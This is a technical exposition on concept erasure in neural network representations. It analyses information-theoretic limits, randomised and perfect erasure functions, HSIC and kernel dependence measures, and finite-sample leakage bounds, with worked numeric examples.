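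A limited version of the inequality does hold if, for every model $f$ in $\mathcal{V}$, the family also contains the model that applies $g$ and then $f$. The family can then predict from $R$ anything it can predict from $g(R)$, so applying $g$ can't increase the usable information. To guard a concept inside a network, $\mathcal{V}$ should therefore contain every function that the remaining layers, followed by a probe, could compute. For a deep network, this family is so large that usable information may differ little from mutual information in practice. Usable information is most helpful when the vectors go to a known, simple model.

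Despite these drawbacks, usable information is much easier to estimate from data when the family is simple. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that usable information also puts many different comparisons on one scale, in bits. The paper describes a version for single inputs, which compares the log probability a model gives the correct label with and without the input. This value is negative when the model would have done better by ignoring the input. Averaging it over a subgroup doesn't give the usable information for that subgroup, because the model learned from the whole population. For example, an audit of gender leakage among nurses needs a probe trained on nurses.

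### How much an independent representation can keep

When utility is $I(X;R)$ and $R$ must be independent of $Z$, the most an eraser can keep follows from a short calculation. Assume that $X$ takes finitely many values. The chain rule splits the information in $R$ about the pair $(X, Z)$ in two ways:

$$I(R;X) + I(R;Z \mid X) = I(R;Z) + I(R;X \mid Z).$$

The second term on the left is zero because $X$ already fixes $R$. The first term on the right is zero by independence. What remains is

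$$I(X;R) = I(R;X \mid Z) = H(X \mid Z) - H(X \mid R, Z) \le H(X \mid Z).$$

The limit is $H(X \mid Z)$, the uncertainty about the vector that remains once the concept is known. An eraser reaches it exactly when $R$ and $Z$ together determine $X$. In Guerner and colleagues' toy example, one verb is always singular and the other always plural, so the concept determines the vector. Therefore $H(X \mid Z) = 0$, and no eraser can keep any information about the vector.

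Simai and colleagues use the equality condition to design a training objective. They train a decoder to reconstruct $X$ from $R$ and $Z$ while penalising dependence between $R$ and $Z$. If the reconstruction is perfect and $R$ is independent of $Z$, then $R$ keeps $H(X \mid Z)$ bits of information about $X$, the most that any representation independent of $Z$ can keep.

The limit isn't always within reach. Let $X$ be uniform on eight values, and let $Z$ mark two of them. Knowing that $X$ is marked leaves two options, and knowing that it is unmarked leaves six, so

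$$H(X \mid Z) = \tfrac14\log_2 2 + \tfrac34\log_2 6 = 2.19 \text{ bits}.$$

A deterministic eraser sorts the eight values into groups and gives each group one output. For the output to be independent of the mark, a quarter of the values in every group must be marked, so a group with one marked value must have three unmarked ones. Since only two values are marked, there can be at most two groups. Each then has four values, so they are equally likely and the best $R$ keeps 1 bit. The missing 1.19 bits are $H(X \mid R, Z)$, the uncertainty about which of the three unmarked values in a group occurred.

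If we mark three values instead of two, every group needs marked and unmarked values in the ratio 3 to 5, so all eight values must form a single group. $R$ is then constant and keeps no information, although the limit is 2.05 bits.

### Randomised erasers

An eraser that may use random numbers can do better. With two marked values, it can map the six unmarked values one-to-one to the outputs 1 to 6, and send the first marked value to 1, 2 or 3 at random and the second to 4, 5 or 6 at random. $R$ is then uniform on the six outputs in both classes, so it is independent of $Z$. $R$ and $Z$ together determine $X$. The information kept is $\log_2 6 - \tfrac14\log_2 3 = 2.19$ bits, which is the limit $H(X \mid Z)$. Zamani and colleagues prove that a randomised eraser can always reach this limit if $Z$ is a function of $X$.

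When can a randomised eraser keep anything at all? For finite $X$ and $Z$, Rassouli and Gündüz (2017), in *On Perfect Privacy and Maximal Correlation*, give a condition on the class probabilities $P(Z=j \mid X=x)$, written as one column for each $x$. The columns must be linearly dependent. This is equivalent to a moment condition: some non-constant function $h(X)$ must have the same average in every class. To see why that is enough, shift $h$ so that its average is zero and let

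$$P(R=1 \mid X=x) = \tfrac12 + c\,h(x),$$

with $c$ small enough to keep the probabilities between 0 and 1. Averaging over a class gives $P(R=1 \mid Z=j) = \tfrac12$ for every $j$. So $R$ is fully independent of $Z$, although only the averages of $h$ matched.

In example (a), the original number already has equal class averages, so a linear eraser would leave the full bit about $Z$ in place. Let $R$ be 1 if the number is +1, 0 if it is −1, and a coin flip if it is 0. This randomised eraser removes all information about $Z$ and keeps half a bit about the original number, which equals $H(X \mid Z)$. A deterministic eraser that removed all information about $Z$ would also remove all information about the number.

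A suitable $h$ always exists if $X$ has more possible values than there are classes, because equal averages impose only $k-1$ conditions. With two values and two classes, it exists only if $X$ and $Z$ are already independent. *Notes on Information-Theoretic Privacy* (2015) proves that if they are dependent in this case, perfect privacy lets no information through. *Principal Inertia Components and Applications* (2017) shows that jointly processing enough independent records can still release a non-trivial amount of information with arbitrarily little leakage, unless the concept $Z$ determines $X$.

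A linear program finds the best randomised eraser. In Rassouli and Gündüz's example, $X$ has four values with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛. The first class makes up 30%, 80%, 50% and 40% of inputs with these values, and 46.25% of all inputs. Every output of $R$ must leave the probability of the first class at 46.25%. For example, an output that comes only from the first two values must mix them in the ratio 67.5 to 32.5. The program lists the simplest such mixtures and finds how often to use each, so that together they reproduce the distribution of $X$ with the least remaining uncertainty. The best $R$ has three outputs and keeps 0.91 bits. It can't reach the limit of 1.31 bits because these values of $X$ don't determine $Z$.

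Rassouli and Gündüz also prove that if $X$ is a single number and is jointly Gaussian with a correlated $Z$, even a randomised $R$ can't be independent of $Z$ unless it is also independent of $X$. A vector $X$ can avoid this problem because some directions may be uncorrelated with $Z$, which in the Gaussian case makes them independent of it.

Each bit of leakage allowed raises the limit by one bit. Zamani and colleagues show that if $I(R;Z) \le \varepsilon$, an eraser can keep at most $H(X \mid Z) + \varepsilon$ bits, and that it can reach this limit if $Z$ is a function of $X$. With two marked values out of eight, keeping 2.5 bits therefore requires leaking at least 0.31 bits. Releasing $X$ unchanged five times out of six, and a blank otherwise, also keeps 2.5 bits but leaks 0.68. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* describes this scheme's leakage as the minimum, but it is only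 an upper bound on the minimum.

Randomness can also leak information. If someone obtains $R$ twice for the same input, with fresh random numbers each time, and the two outputs differ, the input must be one of the marked values. Storing the first output and reusing it prevents this. But for anyone who learns the stored outputs, the map is deterministic, so the 1-bit limit applies if $R$ is to stay independent.

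### Perfect erasure functions

In *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, Chowdhury and colleagues look for erasers that achieve independence and keep all $H(X \mid Z)$ bits. They assume that $X$, $Z$ and $R$ take finitely many values, that there are more possible vectors than classes, and that no vector occurs in two classes. The last assumption makes $Z$ a function of $X$. Any dataset without duplicate vectors trivially satisfies this assumption, but for the whole population it implies that a perfect probe exists. Such a probe is plausible for gender in BERT, but an accuracy of 88% doesn't support assuming one for dialect in the tweets.

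Their *perfect erasure function* works when the class distributions are permutations of one another, meaning that the possible vectors in every class have the same list of probabilities in some order. Suppose each class has four vectors with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The function sends the 0.4 vectors from all classes to one output, the 0.3 vectors to another, and so on. $R$ then has the same distribution in every class, and $R$ and $Z$ together determine $X$.

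A deterministic eraser can't reach the limit without this condition. At the limit, $R$ and $Z$ together determine $X$, so the eraser must be one-to-one within each class and only relabels that class's probabilities. For $R$ to be independent of $Z$, the relabelled lists must then be the same for every class. Simai and colleagues' assumptions amount to the same condition. They assume that a one-to-one function produces each vector from the concept and a second variable independent of it, so the second variable has the same probabilities in every class.

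Perfect erasure does not require the class distributions to be permutations of one another, although Chowdhury and colleagues' slides for *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* state that it is feasible if and only if they are. In the eight-value example, the classes have two and six values, so their distributions cannot be permutations of one another, yet an independent $R$ still keeps 1 bit. The paper itself presents the condition only as a hypothesis about when erasers reach the limit.

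When the classes have unequal distributions, Chowdhury and colleagues use a randomised map. They choose a common output distribution $Q$ and link each class to it by a *minimum entropy coupling*, the joint distribution with the required marginals and the lowest entropy. Each input's output is drawn at random from the coupling, conditional on that input. Finding the exact coupling is NP-hard, but a greedy algorithm comes within 0.53 bits of the minimum entropy. For $Q$, the researchers try each class's own distribution and the result of a numerical search, and the class distributions often work better.

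They state that the limit cannot be reached in the unequal case, which is true of deterministic erasers but not of randomised ones. Their own procedure reaches the limit in the eight-value example. If $Q$ is the distribution of the six unmarked values, the coupling spreads each marked value over three outputs, as in the randomised map above.

They tested the method on three-dimensional artificial data with two classes. With equal class distributions it reached the limit, and with unequal ones it removed the concept but kept less information about $X$. LEACE and INLP kept more information about $X$ but left some about the concept, while two nonlinear methods, FaRM and KRaM, removed the concept but lost much of the other information. All of these figures measure the information a small neural network can use, so the measured zeros support perfect erasure only together with the proof.

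The proof requires the exact class distributions, so it doesn't apply to real embeddings. Chowdhury and colleagues estimated these distributions from samples to erase gender from GloVe word vectors and religion from OpenAI's embeddings of online comments. They report less leakage than with the other methods, and utility similar to that of the nonlinear ones.

### Bits about $X$ and usefulness

$I(X;R)$ has a weakness as a measure of utility, because a perfect erasure function may match up the classes in any way that preserves the probabilities. Suppose $X$ is equally likely to represent a female nurse, a female surgeon, a male nurse or a male surgeon, and $Z$ is gender. One eraser outputs the occupation. Another gives female nurses and male surgeons one output, and female surgeons and male nurses the other. Both outputs are independent of gender, and both keep 1 bit about $X$, the most a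 perfect eraser can keep here. But the second eraser's output doesn't help predict occupation, since the probability that someone is a nurse is 50% given either output.

The second eraser has in effect encrypted the occupation, with gender as the key. The objection to mutual information as a measure of leakage therefore also applies to it as a measure of utility, because it includes information that the intended user can't extract. Chowdhury and colleagues partly avoid this problem on real embeddings by measuring how well a neural network reconstructs the original vectors.

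For continuous vectors, $I(X;R)$ can be infinite. In another of Rassouli and Gündüz's examples, $X$ is uniform between 0 and 1 in one class and between 0 and 2 in the other. Let $R$ be the fractional part of $X$, so that 0.3 and 1.3 both become 0.3. $R$ is uniform between 0 and 1 in both classes, so it is independent of the class. Rounding $R$ to one of $M$ equal intervals leaves $\log_2 M$ bits of information about $X$, which grows without limit as the intervals shrink. Yet if the classes are equally common, the best prediction of $X$ from $R$ has a mean squared error of 0.19, only 31% lower than the 0.27 for a constant guess.

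## Kernel measures: many moment conditions in one number

A finite list of moment conditions can miss a difference between the classes, while mutual information doesn't reflect how hard a difference is to exploit. Kernel methods are a compromise that adds up squared covariances over infinitely many test functions, giving smooth functions more weight than jagged ones. The computation uses only a similarity score for each pair of inputs. With suitable kernels, the total is zero only under independence, but its size depends heavily on the choice of kernel.

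### Kernels

A *kernel* $k(r, r')$ is a similarity score for two vectors that equals the inner product of two longer vectors of features, $k(r,r') = \phi(r)\cdot\phi(r')$. For single numbers, one example is

$$(1 + rr')^2 = 1 + 2rr' + r^2r'^2,$$

which is the inner product of $(1, \sqrt2\,r, r^2)$ and $(1, \sqrt2\,r', r'^2)$. The same formula for vectors, $(1 + r\cdot r')^2$, covers every coordinate and every product of two coordinates. For BERT's vectors that makes nearly 300,000 features, but computing the kernel takes only one ordinary inner product, an addition and a squaring.

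The most common choice is the *Gaussian kernel*, $\exp(-\lVert r - r'\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$. It equals 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a distance set by the *bandwidth* $\sigma$. It has infinitely many features. In one dimension with $\sigma = 1$,

$$e^{-(r-r')^2/2} = \sum_{n=0}^{\infty} \phi_n(r)\,\phi_n(r'), \qquad \phi_n(r) = \frac{e^{-r^2/2}\,r^n}{\sqrt{n!}}.$$

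Each feature is a power of $r$ times a factor that shrinks it when $r$ is far from zero. Unlike the raw powers in ordinary moments, these features are bounded, so rare, very large values of $r$ can't dominate their averages the way they dominated the moments in the lognormal example.

### From covariance to HSIC

Akbari and colleagues build the kernel measure from the linear case. Let $C$ be the cross-covariance matrix of $R$ and $Z$. For unit vectors $u$ and $v$, the covariance between the projections $u\cdot R$ and $v\cdot Z$ is $u^\top C v$. Its largest value is the largest *singular value* of $C$. Each further singular value is the largest covariance left in directions perpendicular to those already found. The sum of the squares of all the singular values equals the sum of the squared entries of $C$, so it is zero exactly when every covariance is zero. In the earlier example of a coordinate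 that averages 2 for men and 1 for women, $C$ has entries 0.249 and −0.249. Its only nonzero singular value is 0.352, and the sum of squares is 0.124.

The next step replaces the projections with functions. A kernel comes with a family of functions $f(r) = w\cdot\phi(r)$, where the length of $w$ is the norm of $f$. In *Kernel Methods for Measuring Independence*, Gretton, Herbrich and colleagues (2005) define the constrained covariance as the largest covariance between one such function of $R$ and one of $Z$, each with norm 1. They prove that it is zero exactly when $R$ and $Z$ are independent, if the kernels are *universal*, meaning that their functions can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region.

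The functions that attain the maximum are called *witness functions* because they show the dependence. The limit on their norm keeps them smooth. Akbari and colleagues point out that without this limit, a function could have a sharp spike at each data point of one class, which would produce a covariance in a finite sample even if the variables were independent.

In example (a), where $R$ is 0 if $Z=1$ and ±1 if $Z=0$, a Gaussian kernel with $\sigma = 1$ gives a witness function of $R$ proportional to the average similarity to the first class minus the average similarity to the second:

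$$f(r) = e^{-r^2/2} - \tfrac12 e^{-(r-1)^2/2} - \tfrac12 e^{-(r+1)^2/2}.$$

The function $f$ is 0.393 at $r = 0$ and 0.039 at $r = \pm1$, so a linear probe that receives $f(R)$ instead of $R$ can separate the classes perfectly.

Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues (2005), in *Measuring statistical dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt norms*, proposed using all the singular values instead of just the largest. The *Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion* (HSIC) is the sum of their squares, or equivalently the sum of squared covariances between the features of $R$ and those of $Z$:

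$$\mathrm{HSIC}(R, Z) = \sum_{m}\sum_{j} \mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi_m(R),\, \psi_j(Z)\big)^2.$$

Here $\psi_j$ are the features of the kernel $\ell(z,z')$ on $Z$. If $Z$ is one-hot and $\ell$ is the *linear kernel* $z\cdot z'$, the features are the entries $Z_j$, so HSIC combines many moment conditions in one number. This kernel is 1 for two inputs of the same class and 0 otherwise.

In example (a), a linear kernel on $R$ gives an HSIC of 0, because its only feature is $r$ itself and the class means are equal. The Gaussian kernel gives 0.044, of which 0.019 comes from $\phi_0$, 0.023 from $\phi_2$ and 0.002 from $\phi_4$. The odd powers contribute nothing because +1 and −1 cancel.

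### Computing HSIC from pairs

For two equally common classes, HSIC with a linear kernel on the label has a simple form. It is a quarter of the difference between two averages:

$$\mathrm{HSIC} = \tfrac14\big(\text{mean similarity within classes} - \text{mean similarity between classes}\big).$$

In example (a), two inputs with $Z=1$ have similarity 1, and two with $Z=0$ have an average similarity of 0.568, so the average within classes is 0.784. Inputs from different classes have similarity 0.607. HSIC is a quarter of the difference, or 0.044. In example (b), where $Z$ records whether two signs agree, the average similarity is 0.509 within classes and 0.135 between them, so HSIC is 0.093.

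Comparing mean squared distances this way would detect only a difference in class means. The Gaussian kernel can detect other differences too because it isn't a quadratic function of distance.

HSIC also measures how far the *joint distribution* of $R$ and $Z$ is from the *product of the marginals*, the distribution that would result from shuffling the labels at random. Suppose each pair $(r, z)$ has the combined features $\phi_m(r)\psi_j(z)$. The average of a combined feature is $\mathbb{E}[\phi_m(R)\psi_j(Z)]$ under the joint distribution and $\mathbb{E}[\phi_m(R)]\,\mathbb{E}[\psi_j(Z)]$ under the product of the marginals. The difference is the covariance, so HSIC is the squared distance between the two average feature vectors. Mutual information compares the same two distributions using KL divergence.

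Multiplying out this squared distance removes the features and leaves only kernels:

$$\mathrm{HSIC} = \mathbb{E}[k(R,R')\,\ell(Z,Z')] + \mathbb{E}[k(R,R')]\,\mathbb{E}[\ell(Z,Z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(R,R')\,\ell(Z,Z'')],$$

where $(R',Z')$ and $(R'',Z'')$ are further independent draws. To estimate it from $n$ inputs, put the similarities of all pairs of vectors in an $n\times n$ matrix $K$ and those of all pairs of labels in a matrix $L$. Then

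$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}} = \frac{1}{n^2}\,\mathrm{trace}(KHLH), \qquad H = I - \frac1n \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top.$$

Multiplying $L$ by $H$ on both sides subtracts the row and column means. The trace is then the sum of the products of matching entries in the result and $K$. Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues say the main advantages of this estimate over earlier kernel measures include its simplicity and that it needs no regularisation setting.

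For four inputs with $R = 0, 0, 1, -1$ and $Z = 1, 1, 0, 0$, the entries of $L$ after centring are +½ for pairs with the same label and −½ for pairs with different labels. The same-label entries of $K$ add up to 6.271 and the others to 4.852. Half the difference is 0.709, and dividing by $n^2 = 16$ gives 0.044. This matches the population value because the four inputs represent example (a) exactly. Some papers, such as *Self-Supervised Learning Using Nonlinear Dependence* (Sepanj, Ghojogh and Fieguth, 2025), divide by $(n-1)^2$ instead, which makes little difference for large $n$.

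### What each choice of kernels detects

A kernel is *characteristic* if no two distributions have the same average feature vector. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) gives the Gaussian kernel as the standard example. The linear kernel on $R$ isn't characteristic, since its average feature vector is only the mean. If the kernels on $R$ and $Z$ are both characteristic, HSIC is zero exactly when $R$ and $Z$ are independent.

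For class labels the proof is short. Let $\mu_j$ be the average of $\phi(R)$ in class $j$ and $\mu$ the overall average. The covariance of $\phi(R)$ with $Z_j$ is $P(Z=j)(\mu_j - \mu)$, so with a linear kernel on the one-hot label

$$\mathrm{HSIC} = \sum_j P(Z=j)^2\,\lVert\mu_j - \mu\rVert^2.$$

This quantity is zero only if every class has the same average feature vector. If the kernel on $R$ is characteristic, equal averages imply that $R$ has the same distribution in every class. The linear kernel on $Z$ is enough because the average of a one-hot label is the vector of class probabilities, which determines the label's distribution.

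| Kernel on $R$ | Kernel on $Z$ | What HSIC = 0 requires |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear | Zero cross-covariance |
| $(1 + r\cdot r')^N$ | Linear, one-hot $Z$ | Equal class moments up to order $N$ |
| Characteristic | Linear, one-hot $Z$ | Independence |
| Characteristic | Linear, continuous $Z$ | $\mathbb{E}[Z \mid R]$ is constant |
| Characteristic | Characteristic | Independence |

The fourth row matters for concepts such as age. To see why it holds, suppose $Z$ is a single number and let $m(R) = \mathbb{E}[Z \mid R]$. HSIC is zero exactly when $\mathbb{E}[\phi(R)(m(R) - \mathbb{E}[Z])] = 0$. In that case, we can weight the distribution of $R$ in two ways, by the excess where $m(R)$ is above $\mathbb{E}[Z]$ and by the shortfall where it is below. The two sets of weights have the same total because the differences average to zero. If that total weren't zero, rescaling would give two probability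 distributions with the same average features. Under a characteristic kernel, such distributions must be identical, but these two can't be, because they lie on separate regions. So the total is zero, and $m(R)$ equals $\mathbb{E}[Z]$ with probability 1.

The earlier example $Z = eR$, with $R$ standard normal and $e$ a random sign, shows that this condition does not imply independence. A Gaussian kernel on $R$ and a linear kernel on $Z$ give an HSIC of exactly 0, although $|Z| = |R|$. With Gaussian kernels of bandwidth 1 on both variables, HSIC is 0.0165. An eraser for a continuous concept therefore needs either a characteristic kernel on the concept too, or class labels such as age bands.

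A conditional version of HSIC could test for leaks within an occupation, like those that He and colleagues found within task labels after LEACE. Behnam and Wang predict each variable from the conditioning variable by kernel regression, subtract the predictions and compute the HSIC of what remains. Their theorem assumes that the noise terms are additive and, taken together, independent of the conditioning variable. Without that assumption, the method can miss dependence. Suppose that nurses and surgeons are equally common, half of each are women, and $R = Z$ for nurses but $R = 1 - Z$ for surgeons, with gender $Z$ coded as 0 or 1. Both variables average ½ in each occupation, so subtracting the averages leaves ±½. The remainders are equal for nurses and have opposite signs for surgeons, so they are independent in the pooled data and their HSIC is zero, although $R$ determines gender within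 each occupation. Computing HSIC separately for each occupation avoids the problem if there are enough biographies of each.

### Distance correlation

Statisticians often use a related measure with no bandwidth, *distance covariance*, which Gábor Székely, Maria Rizzo and Nail Bakirov introduced in 2007. Its square has the same three terms as HSIC, but with the distances $\lVert R - R'\rVert$ and $\lVert Z - Z'\rVert$ in place of the kernels. Dino Sejdinovic and colleagues later showed that this square equals HSIC with particular kernels built from distances, up to a constant factor. *Distance correlation* rescales distance covariance to lie between 0 and 1. If the average distances are finite, it is zero if and only if $R$ and $Z$ are independent.

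In example (a), with the label coded as 0 or 1, the squared distance covariance is 1/8, twice the martingale difference divergence found earlier, as it must be for a binary label. The distance correlation is 0.67. Multiplying all of $R$ by a constant leaves the distance correlation unchanged, which is its main advantage over HSIC with a fixed bandwidth. Stretching only one coordinate can still change it.

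### Why a small HSIC can hide a full bit

Dividing $R$ by ten in example (a) gives values of 0 and ±0.1. A probe can still predict $Z$ perfectly, and the mutual information stays at 1 bit because the scaling is invertible. But a Gaussian kernel with $\sigma = 1$ is close to 1 for every pair of these values. The average similarity is 0.99505 within classes and 0.99501 between them, and HSIC falls from 0.044 to about 0.000009.

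HSIC falls this steeply because a wide Gaussian kernel behaves almost like a linear one. When vectors are much closer together than the bandwidth, differences in class means contribute to HSIC in proportion to the square of the scale, and differences in variances contribute in proportion to its fourth power. The class means are equal here, so dividing $R$ by ten divides HSIC by nearly 5,000.

Simai and colleagues use the same idea to prove that mutual information isn't a function of HSIC:

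1. Take two pairs of dependent variables with different mutual information, and fix the Gaussian kernels.
2. Multiply one variable in each pair by a positive number $a$. The mutual information doesn't change.
3. As $a$ falls from 1 towards 0, HSIC falls continuously to 0, because the kernel on the scaled variable approaches 1 everywhere. It therefore passes through every value between its starting value and 0.
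4. Choose any positive value below both starting values. Each pair reaches it at some $a$, so two pairs have the same HSIC and different mutual information.

For example, two jointly Gaussian pairs of standard normal variables with correlations of 0.5 and 0.9 have mutual information of 0.21 and 1.20 bits. With $\sigma = 1$ for both kernels, their HSIC is 0.011 and 0.051. Multiplying one variable of the second pair by 0.28 lowers its HSIC to 0.011 as well. Multiplying by 0.2 instead lowers it to 0.006, below that of the first pair, although the second pair still has nearly six times the mutual information.

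Both measures are zero exactly under independence, so minimising either one has the same goal when removing a concept. They differ more when the aim is to preserve information. Akbari and colleagues reward a high HSIC between the erased and original vectors, but Simai and colleagues object that this may favour representations that suit the kernel over those that keep the most information. Akbari and colleagues also point out that HSIC sums the squared singular values, so optimising only the total is likely to sacrifice the weaker ones, even if they carry information the task needs. They add several HSIC terms to make this less likely, while Simai and colleagues preserve information by reconstructing the original vector.

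### Normalisation and bandwidth

A neural network trained to lower HSIC with a fixed bandwidth could do so just by outputting smaller numbers. Simai and colleagues prevent this by scaling every vector to length 1 before they compute the kernel. Akbari and colleagues tried this and also tried scaling each coordinate to variance 1, and found that unit length worked better. Sepanj and colleagues also recommend unit length from experience, for a training method unrelated to erasure. After this scaling, HSIC does not measure any dependence between the concept and the lengths of the original vectors, which could still encode it. The guarantee covers the vectors that people actually use only if those are normalised too.

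The bandwidth $\sigma$ is usually set to the median distance between pairs of vectors. In example (a) the median is 1. After the division by ten it is 0.1, and HSIC returns to 0.044. Simai and colleagues recompute the median for every batch of training data and keep $\sigma$ at 0.05 or above so that the kernel doesn't degenerate.

The median rule corrects only for the overall scale. Suppose we add a second coordinate to example (a) that is pure noise with standard deviation 10. The median distance rises to about 9.6, and HSIC falls to about 0.000006, although the first coordinate still determines $Z$. Scaling each coordinate to variance 1 would fix this case.

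No scaling helps when the dependence is not smooth. In the earlier example with 20 signs, $Z$ records whether the number of −1s is even or odd. The median rule gives $\sigma = \sqrt{40}$, and HSIC is then about $3\times10^{-33}$, far below the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic. But the signs determine $Z$ completely, and even a single threshold on their sum predicts it better than chance. Akbari and colleagues explicitly assume that any dependence worth detecting is smooth. That seems reasonable for an attribute that a network encodes for later use, but training an eraser to minimise HSIC favours moving information into patterns that barely affect HSIC.

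A narrower kernel gives more weight to fine patterns, including accidental ones. When $\sigma$ is far smaller than the distance between any two vectors, each vector is similar only to itself and $K$ becomes the identity matrix. The estimate is then $\big(1 - \sum_j p_j^2\big)/n$, where $p_j$ is the share of class $j$, no matter which vector has which label. Akbari and colleagues varied the bandwidth and found similar results over a broad range, though narrow kernels erased more aggressively. They attribute the more aggressive erasure to accidental patterns in the sample.

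### Random Fourier features

The matrix $K$ has $n^2$ entries. For all 393,423 biographies that would be 155 billion numbers, or about 620 GB at four bytes each. Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht proposed a cheaper approximation in 2007, based on the fact that the Gaussian kernel is an average of waves:

$$e^{-\lVert r-r'\rVert^2/2\sigma^2} = \mathbb{E}_w\big[\cos(w\cdot r)\cos(w\cdot r') + \sin(w\cdot r)\sin(w\cdot r')\big].$$

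The frequency vector $w$ has independent normal coordinates with standard deviation $1/\sigma$. Drawing a few thousand frequencies and averaging over them approximates the kernel. The cosines and sines are then an explicit, finite list of features, called *random Fourier features*, and HSIC is approximately the sum of squared entries of an ordinary covariance matrix between these features and $Z$. With $D$ features, memory grows as $nD$ instead of $n^2$. The largest setting that Akbari and colleagues list has 6,000 features, which would need about 9.4 GB for all the biographies.

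These are the waves that Bierens used to test conditional means. In example (a), the covariance of $\cos(wR)$ with one entry of the label is ±¼(1 − cos $w$), which is nonzero for almost every frequency $w$. Squaring it, averaging over $w$ and adding the two entries gives 0.044 again. Scale matters because most of the waves have frequencies of around 1, so they hardly change between 0 and 0.1.

Akbari and colleagues found that approximate features on the whole dataset consistently worked better than exact kernels on small batches. Simai and colleagues compared the two at equal batch sizes of 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 on three datasets. The difference between task accuracy and concept leakage changed by at most 1.9 percentage points, and neither version was consistently better. At the largest size, the exact kernel took eight times as long and needed about 9.3 GiB of memory, against a reported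 peak of 5.15 GB with random features. The memory saving probably comes from avoiding the additional $n\times n$ matrices that centring and gradients require, since the main matrix is the same size in both versions when 16,384 features are used for a batch of 16,384.

A finite set of waves isn't characteristic, because two different distributions can have the same average for every wave in the set. An eraser trained against a fixed set could therefore, in principle, match those averages without removing the concept. Drawing new frequencies after training guards against this. If $R$ is bounded and depends on the class, even one new random frequency gives a nonzero covariance with probability 1, though the covariance may be too small to detect in a sample.

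### Linear erasure in a kernel's feature space

A Gaussian kernel's features can detect any dependence, which suggests computing those features and applying a linear eraser to them. Two methods do this. *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) extends SAL, the orthogonal projection tested earlier alongside LEACE, to a kernel's feature space and calls the result kSAL. It reports that kSAL has better task accuracy than earlier methods and needs relatively few labelled examples. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) extends RLACE in the same way.

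Akbari and colleagues explain that neither method gives independence, because both protect only against predictors that are linear in the chosen features. In example (a), with $X$ as the original number, the quadratic features $(x, x^2)$ have class averages (0, 0) and (0, 1). A linear eraser deletes the second feature and keeps the first. The output is then $X$ itself, and squaring it recovers the concept.

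A characteristic kernel doesn't help. Let $A$ be any affine eraser in the feature space of any kernel. To equalise the class means in example (a), it must satisfy

$$A\phi(0) = \tfrac12\big(A\phi(1) + A\phi(-1)\big).$$

The image of 0 therefore lies halfway between the images of 1 and −1. Either all three coincide and the output is constant, or the output is another copy of example (a), with one class in the middle and the other at both ends. With the Gaussian kernel and an orthogonal projection, each end lies 0.66 from the middle. A probe that measures distance from the middle always identifies the class, so the output still carries the full bit about $Z$. The output's HSIC, computed with a new Gaussian kernel with $\sigma = 1$, is 0.012. Repeating the procedure on this output produces another copy, with the ends at ±0.54.

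This is consistent with the theorem about characteristic kernels, which says that if $\phi(R)$ has the same average in every class, then $R$ is independent of the class. Kernelised linear erasure equalises the averages of its output, $A\phi(X)$, rather than the averages of the output's features, so the result is only linear guardedness in a larger space. Akbari and colleagues note that equal averages would imply independence if the feature vectors were approximately Gaussian. With the Gaussian kernel, the feature vectors can't be exactly Gaussian, because $k(x,x) = 1$, so they all have length 1.

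Independence requires $\mathrm{HSIC}(r(X), Z) = 0$, with the kernel applied to the eraser's output. Changing $r$ therefore changes the features that HSIC compares. This problem has no closed-form solution like LEACE's, so Obliviator and the conditional autoencoder of Simai and colleagues both train neural networks to reduce HSIC step by step.

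## Estimating dependence and testing for it with finite data

The worked examples so far specified the whole distribution of $R$ and $Z$. Someone auditing real vectors has only a sample, ideally of labelled examples that were not used to train the eraser. They can use this sample to show that a concept is still present, but showing that it is gone is much harder and requires further assumptions.

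### Every probe gives a lower bound

For a class label, mutual information equals the entropy of the label minus the lowest cross-entropy that any classifier can reach:

$$I(R;Z) = H(Z) - \inf_q \mathbb{E}[-\log q(Z \mid R)],$$

where $q(j \mid r)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to class $j$ after seeing $r$. The true class probabilities reach the lowest value, which is $H(Z \mid R)$.

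McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, propose estimating mutual information as a difference of two entropies, each found by minimising a cross-entropy. In general the result is neither an upper nor a lower bound, because both entropies come out too high. With a class label, however, counting the labels gives $H(Z)$ almost exactly, so only the second entropy is too high. Every classifier then gives a lower bound:

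$$I(R;Z) \;\ge\; H(Z) - \mathbb{E}[-\log q(Z \mid R)].$$

David Barber and Felix Agakov published this bound in 2003. Xu and colleagues define usable information as the most that a given family of probes can achieve.

The bound holds only on data the probe was not trained on. A probe that has memorised its training labels has a cross-entropy near zero on them, which would suggest a full leak even if the labels were random. Overconfidence makes the bound too low. Suppose a probe for a two-class label always assigns 90% probability to its answer but is right only 56% of the time. Its cross-entropy is 1.55 bits, while the label's entropy is at most 1 bit, so the bound is negative and uninformative. If the probe assigned 56% instead, its cross-entropy would be 0.99 bits.

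Erasure papers usually report a probe's accuracy, which Fano's inequality converts into a lower bound on mutual information without using the probe's stated probabilities. As before, an error rate $e$ with two classes implies $I(R;Z) \ge H(Z) - h(e)$, where $h(e)$ is the entropy of a coin that has probability $e$ of heads. (With $k$ classes, one also subtracts $e\log_2(k-1)$.) After erasing gender from the biographies, Simai and colleagues report a probe accuracy of about 56%, which they describe as approximately random chance. But 53.7% of the biographies describe men, so $H(Z)$ is 0.9960 bits, while the 44% error rate gives $h(0.44) = 0.9896$ bits. At least 0.006 bits about gender therefore remain, compared with at least 0.94 bits in the unedited vectors. On a test set of 10,000 biographies, the 2.3-point gap between the probe's accuracy and the share of men would be more than four standard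 errors.

They train each probe three times and report the highest accuracy, which raises the measured leak slightly. They also train each eraser five times and report the run with the best trade-off between leakage and utility, which probably lowers it.

A low accuracy limits the information only loosely. Even if no probe could exceed 56%, the vectors could hold up to 0.116 bits about gender, 18 times the lower bound. They would hold that much if they revealed gender with certainty for 12% of people (men making up 9.7% of all people and women 2.3%) and left everyone else equally likely to be a man or a woman.

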